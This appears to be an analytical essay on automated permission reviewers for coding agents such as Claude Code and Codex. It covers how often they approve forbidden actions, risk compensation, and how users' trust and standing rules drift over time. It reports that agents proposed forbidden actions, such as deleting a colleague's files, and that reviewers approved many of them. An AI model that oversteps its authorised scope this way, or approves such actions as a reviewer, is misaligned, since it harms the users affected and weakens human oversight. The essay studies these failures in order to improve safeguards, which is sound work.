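An independent test in November was much less favourable. Yang, Zhou and colleagues gave Claude Code, Codex and Qwen Code 128 maintenance tasks with deliberately incomplete instructions (*Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, 2026). One task was to delete old experiment files, but the instructions didn't specify whose. The answer key allowed deleting only the user's own files, but the agent proposed deleting a colleague's and the reviewer approved it. Across all tasks, the three reviewers approved 54%, 93% and 80% of the actions that the answer key ruled out.

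The standard is severe because, for 132 of the 143 forbidden actions, the rule against them was neither in the request nor in anything the agent had looked up. But real users leave things out too, and Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* explains that auto mode encourages Claude to keep working without stopping for clarifying questions.

The researchers then added one sentence to each request to state its limits, such as whose files the agent could delete, and had the reviewers judge the same actions again.

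| Reviewer | Forbidden actions approved, vague request | Same, limits stated | Permitted actions blocked, vague request | Same, limits stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

The figures for Claude Code cover only 24 forbidden actions, and the reviewer approved 13, 10 and 16 of the same 24 on three occasions. The improvement is still far larger than that variation. By contrast, using a stronger model as the reviewer didn't reduce wrong approvals for Codex or Qwen Code.

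When the agents repeated the whole tasks with the limits stated, none of them proposed a forbidden action in 384 attempts. The share of tasks that ended as the user wanted also rose, from 25% to 94% for Claude Code and from 34% to 99% for Codex. Stating the limits therefore improves the results of ordinary sessions, which gives users a reason to keep doing it after they have stopped worrying about disasters. These results are probably the best that stating limits can achieve, because the researchers took the limits from the answer key and a user would forget some.

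### How much extra delegation would cancel the gain?

If a reviewer misses 17% of harmful actions and people use the agent exactly as before, review cuts expected harm by 83%. The gain disappears if people respond by delegating about six times as much risky work (1/0.17). Because the 17% is uncertain, the break-even point could be anywhere from about 3 to 11 times as much. If users' requests are so vague that the reviewer misses 54% of harmful actions, the break-even point is less than twice as much.

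The comparison also depends on how many dangerous commands the user would catch without the reviewer. Switching to the reviewer would still cut harm by about 80% for a user who catches 13.6% of them, but would raise it by 70% for a user who really catches 90%. Anthropic likewise calls auto mode "arguably a regression" for people who approve every action carefully.

A user can easily raise the stakes of an agent's work sixfold, though a sixfold increase in its working hours is hard to imagine. Suppose a user trusts the reviewer enough to move an agent from a test copy, where a mistake would lose 3 hours, to the live system, where it would lose 300. The agent does no more work than before, but each failure that gets through does 100 times as much damage. The reviewer alone would reduce the average loss per attempted disaster from 300 hours to 51, and the imperfect backup described earlier would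 alone reduce it to 35. Together they would reduce it to about 6, if the backup is no more likely to fail in the cases the reviewer misses than in others.

Risk compensation is when people take more risks because they feel protected. The economist Sam Peltzman argued in 1975 that American drivers had done this after the law required safer cars, and economists have disputed the size of the effect ever since. There is little direct evidence on whether users of AI agents do the same. Trębacz and colleagues write that the reviewer increases OpenAI's confidence in running long tasks without a person watching. Nuro, an Anthropic customer, runs research agents overnight in auto mode. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) describes human review as the bottleneck once sessions last for hours or run in parallel. People evidently delegate more when they have a reviewer, as the companies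 intended, but none of these accounts measures whether the work they delegate is also more dangerous.

The only figure for output suggests a modest change, with auto mode's business customers shipping 25% more code. If risky actions also rose by 25%, expected harm would still fall by 79%.

Many users already had little protection. Anthropic reports that 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that skips permission checks, and that Gusto, a software company, adopted auto mode because its engineers were growing tired of prompts and moving towards skipping the checks. OpenAI found that its own prompts also led people to choose riskier settings. For these users, a reviewer that seldom interrupts could reduce risk even if it makes them somewhat bolder. Risk compensation is a bigger concern for people who used to approve actions by hand and therefore kept their agents away from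 live systems.

Anthropic also examined sessions from May and June that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with auto mode. This difference is some evidence against full compensation, but the percentages don't account for any increase in how many sessions people ran. If auto mode led to 2.6 times as many flagged sessions, the number of harmful ones would be about the same. Users also chose their own mode, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

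The default changed to auto mode for individual and team accounts on 14 August, while enterprise accounts stayed as they were for a time. Anthropic therefore had a better opportunity to check whether individual and team users then gave their agents wider access, and whether that access grew faster than it did among enterprise users.

### Does the problem return one level up?

A reviewer that rarely fails also builds up a clean record. Suppose an agent would cause a catastrophe in 1 in 1,000 sessions without review. A reviewer that blocks 83% of these catastrophes reduces the rate to about 1 in 5,900, and 88% of users will then see none in 750 sessions. With a much worse reviewer that blocks only 60%, 74% of users will still see none. A clean record is therefore very weak evidence of how good a reviewer is, and users could come to trust either one completely.

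Users do see the reviewer's blocks, but most of those will be false alarms. Tang and colleagues found hard-to-reverse damage in 1 in 1,870 sessions. If a session has 40 actions and the reviewer needlessly blocks 0.4% of them, it would block about 300 harmless actions for each attempt at such damage. Some of its other blocks would prevent smaller harms, but a user who has to rule on a block will usually be right to overrule it, and may learn to do so without checking the action.

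Companies reduce this problem by keeping most blocks away from the user. When Claude Code blocks an action, the agent tries another route or asks, and manual approval returns only after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. The few requests that reach the user may get more attention because they are unusual, or less because the user hasn't practiced judging commands for weeks.

Users can also gradually weaken standing limits by adding exceptions for convenience. In June, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without a prompt, and that share was growing by about 5 percentage points every five weeks. Auto mode ignores the broadest of these rules. Rules that forbid an action are more reliable because Claude Code enforces them in every mode, including the one that skips other checks.

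The reviewer doesn't seem to become more lenient over time. In the tester study, people refused fewer dangerous commands as a session went on, but auto mode's block rate stayed level. Language models can underweight rare events. In *LLM Agents Display Human Biases but Exhibit Distinct Learning Patterns*, Horowitz and Plonsky (2025) found that GPT-4o mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash did so when they learned from feedback over 100 rounds, reacting mostly to the latest outcome. A reviewer may not have this weakness if it applies fixed rules to each action and doesn't learn from the outcomes of earlier approvals.

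But the people who write those rules have the same lopsided experience as users. Customers complain about needless blocks every day, while missed catastrophes are rare and may never be discovered. Anthropic's second stage accepted more misses in return for fewer interruptions. That may well be the right choice, since people would probably turn off a reviewer that blocked three harmless actions per session, but companies will face the same pressure at every later adjustment. They can counter it by testing each new version on invented dangerous actions, as OpenAI and Cursor already do because the worst cases are too rare in their own records.
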